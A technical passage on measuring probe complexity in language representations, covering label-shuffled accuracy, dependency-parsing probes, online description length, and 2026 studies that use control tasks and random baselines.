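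Scaling representations to a common length also does not equalise the norm a probe needs to memorise labels at different widths. If 600 inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with an average squared length of 1, and each is given a random label of +1 or −1, a standard formula gives the average squared length of the shortest weight vector that assigns every input a score equal to its label. This average is 600 × d/(d − 601), where d is the width, so the vector's length is about 53 at width 768 and about 27 at width 4,096. Inputs in the wider space are closer to perpendicular, so fitting one label disturbs the others less and the probe can memorise all 600 with about half the norm.

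## Measuring memorisation directly with shuffled labels

Pimentel and colleagues also measured complexity without looking at a probe's weights. They shuffled the training labels, trained the same kind of probe on them, and recorded its accuracy on those training examples. The shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, so this label-shuffled accuracy measures how much the probe can memorise. The idea goes back to a 2017 experiment in which image classifiers learned shuffled labels.

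### Tokens instead of word types

Suppose "dog" occurs four times in the training text, always as a noun. Hewitt and Liang's control task would give all four occurrences the same random tag, so a probe that learned the tag could reuse it in a new sentence. Shuffling moves the labels between tokens, so the four occurrences might become noun, verb, noun and adjective. These labels don't help the probe predict the label of a fifth occurrence. Accuracy on new text would stay near chance however much the probe had memorised, so Pimentel and colleagues measured memorisation by accuracy on the training set.

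This score has some advantages over rank and the nuclear norm. It cannot exceed 1, so the hypervolume needs no arbitrary cap. It applies to any classifier, including networks with hidden layers. Unlike rank, it also reflects the extra capacity that a two-class probe gains from a wider representation.

The measure resembles Rademacher complexity, which is the best possible fit to random labels, averaged over many labellings. One training run on one shuffle approximates this, and it can underestimate the capacity if training does not find the best fit.

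Pimentel and colleagues also tried shuffling both the words and the labels, which they call the fully shuffled measure. BERT then processes the words in a random order, so its vectors no longer reflect real sentences, though word frequencies stay the same. Neural networks can memorise structured inputs more easily than noise, and the difference between this score and the one with only the labels shuffled shows how much a probe benefits from that structure. They used the fully shuffled measure only for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, because word order does not affect vectors that ignore context.

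### Part-of-speech results

For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with zero to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer, and varying amounts of dropout. Only about eight of each 50 had no hidden layers and were therefore linear probes. The nuclear norm experiments used only linear probes, so differences between the two sets of results can come from the probes as well as the measure.

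The table gives the part-of-speech hypervolumes when label-shuffled accuracy is the measure of complexity.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| fastText | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-hot | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

When measured with shuffled labels, one-hot vectors tie with random vectors in English and score lower in the other four languages. By nuclear norm, one-hot vectors score much higher than random vectors in all five languages, with 0.84 against 0.58 in Basque.

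One possible reason is that label-shuffled accuracy reflects the labels that the trained one-hot vectors can store, while the nuclear norm of W does not. The other is that a network with hidden layers can reach higher accuracy with fixed random vectors than a linear probe can.

The scores of BERT and fastText help to separate these explanations. Switching from the norm to label-shuffled accuracy lowers both by about 0.15 in Basque, which gives a rough idea of how much the change of scale matters. One-hot vectors lose 0.27, and random vectors gain 0.05. In English, BERT and fastText each lose 0.12, one-hot vectors lose 0.15 and random vectors gain 0.07. One-hot vectors lose more than BERT and fastText, as the storage explanation predicts, but only slightly more in English. Most of the change in both languages comes from the random vectors, and the more powerful probes alone could account for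 that.

The measure also treats contextual vectors differently from word vectors. If the four occurrences of "dog" have the labels noun, verb, noun and adjective, a probe on fastText receives the same vector each time and can label at most two correctly. BERT produces four different vectors, so a probe on BERT can memorise all four labels. The same network can therefore count as more complex on BERT, which lowers BERT's hypervolume.

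This effect is probably strongest in Marathi. The Marathi treebank is so small that a linear probe on BERT has more than three weights per word and can probably memorise most of the shuffled labels. BERT scores 0.50 on Marathi, below fastText's 0.57, although it led by 0.02 with the nuclear norm as the complexity measure.

Hypervolumes based on shuffled labels also have a lower maximum than those based on the nuclear norm. A probe that always guesses the most common tag gets that tag's share of the shuffled labels right without memorising anything. If the share is 17%, even a perfect probe that cannot memorise would have a complexity of 0.17 and a hypervolume of 0.83. ALBERT's English score of 0.80 is therefore close to the maximum, and being lower than its 0.93 under the nuclear norm does not mean it did worse.

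Shuffling the words as well as the labels hardly affected these results. BERT's hypervolume changed by at most 0.02 in any of the five languages, on both part-of-speech and dependency-arc labelling. Even in a scrambled sentence, BERT gives different tokens different vectors, which may be all a probe needs to memorise their labels.

### Dependency parsing

In dependency parsing, the probe must find the word that each word depends on, called its head. Pimentel and colleagues used a simplified version of an existing parser. One network transforms each word's vector for its role as a possible head, and a second network with the same design transforms it for its role as a dependent. A matrix W then gives every pair of words a score:

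score(i, j) = (head vector of word i)ᵀ W (dependent vector of word j)

For each word j, a softmax over all words i gives the probability that word i is the head of word j. The original parser also had a recurrent network that mixed information between words. Pimentel and colleagues removed it, so that any information about context had to come from the representation.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
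|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

In English, ALBERT and BERT both have a hypervolume of 0.57, and RoBERTa has one of 0.54, again based on shuffled labels. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations contain much more syntax than word vectors do.

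These scores differ from the nuclear norm results for part-of-speech tagging in task, measure and probes, so it is better to compare them in two steps. The next table shows BERT's lead over fastText.

| Language | Part of speech, norm | Part of speech, shuffled labels | Parsing, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
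| Marathi | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Turkish | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

Changing the measure and the probes does not change the gap between BERT and fastText in English, and shifts it by 0.02 to 0.04 in BERT's favour in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Changing the task shifts it by 0.05 to 0.13 in BERT's favour in all five languages. The harder task therefore accounts for most of BERT's lead.

One-hot vectors still gave the best parsing results when the nuclear norm was very low, so the harder task does not explain why they lost their advantage among simple probes. The change of measure or of probes is a more likely cause, but the size of its effect is unknown without norm-based hypervolumes for parsing.

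In the parsing experiments, accuracy on the shuffled heads overstates memorisation because Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the heads within each sentence. If the main verb is the head of three words in a six-word sentence, it is still the head of three words after shuffling, though perhaps different ones. A probe that always picks the main verb gets half the heads right in both versions without memorising anything. The overstatement is larger for representations that make main verbs easy to find.

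This may also explain why shuffling the words matters more for parsing. Pimentel and colleagues report that, in English, the probes memorised much less when both words and heads were shuffled. They attribute the difference to unstructured input, but shuffling the words may also break the link between being a verb and often being a head.

### Description length

Voita and Titov's description length, which counts the bits needed to send the labels, also avoids rank and the nuclear norm. Their online code sends the labels in blocks:

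1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, its training settings (including the random seed) and the sizes of the blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block without using a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
3. Both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
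5. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and four equally common labels. Encoding the first 100 labels without a probe takes 2 bits each, or 200 bits. With a probe trained on those 100, the next 100 might take an average of 1.2 bits each, or 120 bits. With a probe trained on the first 200, the next 200 might take 0.8 bits each, and with one trained on the first 400, the last 600 might take 0.5 bits each. The total is 200 + 120 + 160 + 300 = 780 bits, compared with 2,000 without a probe.

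The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can train the same probe, so there is no need to measure their size. Memorising earlier labels saves bits only if it helps to predict later ones. If the labels are shuffled token by token, each one still takes about 2 bits or more to encode, however well the probe fits the labels it has already seen. A wide representation lengthens the code only if its probe needs more examples to predict well.

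A control task with one random label per word type falls between these cases, because a probe can reuse a memorised label when the word occurs again. On ELMo1, Voita and Titov's control labels take about 0.49 bits per word to encode, compared with 0.09 for the real tags and 5.49 without a probe.

The length of the online code depends on the probe's calibration, the block sizes and the training settings, as well as on accuracy. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence adds at least 6.6 bits to the code, so a poorly calibrated probe can have a long code even when most of its answers are right. A powerful probe that learns the task quickly will have a short code.

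### Control probes in 2026

Recent work on language models uses control labels to rule out particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied a hidden state from the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a separate linear probe to predict this label from the state.

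A probe could do well on this task just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning, because states from early positions recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. One gives every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions.

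The table gives each probe's average score on questions outside its training data. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random, fixed by position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

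Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success on average. But the Qwen probe clearly failed on one task, about judging causes, where it scored 0.524, which is 0.021 below the control with labels fixed by position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas scored these controls on new questions, so the scores don't measure how many training labels a probe can store. They also gave each control probe the penalty on squared weights that they had chosen for the corresponding probe with real labels. A control probe might have done better with a penalty chosen for its own labels.

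They report neither the rank nor the nuclear norm of the probes. With two classes, the rank would always be 1. The nuclear norm would be easy to compute, and they had already standardised each coordinate, but the norm would not show whether the probe relied on position.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task to decide which results to accept. Nadaf tested six language models on 12 tasks, looking for cases where adding a vector to a model's activations made it answer correctly, even though applying the model's output layer to its intermediate activations did not produce the answer. In ten such cases, Nadaf trained a probe with hidden layers to find the answer, which succeeded in five cases and failed in the other five.

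Requiring a minimum selectivity also ruled out six apparent successes on a task that asks for an object's colour. The probes had put the correct colour among their ten highest-scoring answers more than 82% of the time. Nadaf attributes this to the overall frequency of the labels. There are few common colours, so a list of ten will often include the right one even if the probe uses no information about the object. Rank and the nuclear norm would not have caught this reliably, since a probe can learn which labels are common with very small weights, or with its bias alone.

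In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), rank refers to the number of directions removed from a model. Researchers often delete a probe's direction and take any drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model needed the information. Jiang trained a new probe after each deletion, and it recovered the original accuracy even when every direction that the first probe read was gone. A probe's rank therefore doesn't limit how many directions carry the information.

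Jiang then removed larger subspaces, using random subspaces of the same size as a control. In one small transformer trained to track nested brackets, removing 32 of the 128 dimensions along probe directions reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 83%, while removing 32 random dimensions reduced it by 4%. With 100 dimensions removed, the reductions were 93% for probe directions and 59% for random ones. As with shuffled labels, the results are hard to interpret without the random baseline.

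Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) mention the same concern about probe accuracy in *Cosine Misleads* and check their probe result by intervening on the model. They studied vision-language models that produce intermediate vectors before answering a question about an image. In the baseline model, a linear probe predicted the answer with 69.1% accuracy from the state that produces the answer, but only 32.5% from the intermediate vector. Setting the intermediate vectors to zero lowered the model's accuracy by just 2.6 points, which supports the probe result that these vectors carried little information about the answer.

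The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends simple probes, control-task baselines, comparisons with random representations and description length. Its guidance on probing does not mention rank or the nuclear norm. It describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but does not say that each word type must keep its label. If someone randomised the label of each token separately and then tested on new text, any probe would score near chance on the control task, and selectivity would be little more than ordinary accuracy minus a constant.

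### The costs of shuffling

Measuring label-shuffled accuracy requires a second training run for every probe. The fully shuffled measure requires a third, along with new activations for the scrambled text. Pimentel and colleagues still consider their shuffled measures much faster than penalising the norm, because they leave the training procedure unchanged. Repeating the shuffle to see how much the score varies would require more runs.

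Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. They often stop once accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. With shuffled labels, that accuracy never improves, so this rule would end training before the probe had memorised much. Training for a fixed number of passes over the data avoids this, but the score then depends on the number chosen.

The shuffle should also preserve how labels are grouped in the real task. Suppose a dataset contains 100 statements of 50 tokens each, and every token has its statement's label, true or false. Shuffling the labels token by token creates 5,000 unrelated labels, far more than the roughly 1,500 that a two-class linear probe on 768 coordinates can usually fit. But the probe may only need to recognise 100 statements to memorise the real labels. Shuffling labels between whole statements would test for this, whereas shuffling by token would make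 the probe look less prone to memorisation than it is.

Small datasets cause the opposite problem. With 1,000 examples, linear probes on representations of width 4,096 and 5,120 can both fit any labels, so both can reach a label-shuffled accuracy of 1, and the measure then does not distinguish between them. This is common with large language models, because their activations are wide and their probing datasets often contain only a few thousand examples.

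Like control accuracy, the score depends on both the probe and the representation. If the same network memorises more labels from BERT than from fastText, the reason may be BERT's greater width, its use of a different vector for each occurrence of a word, or the scale of its activations, which affects how quickly the probe learns.
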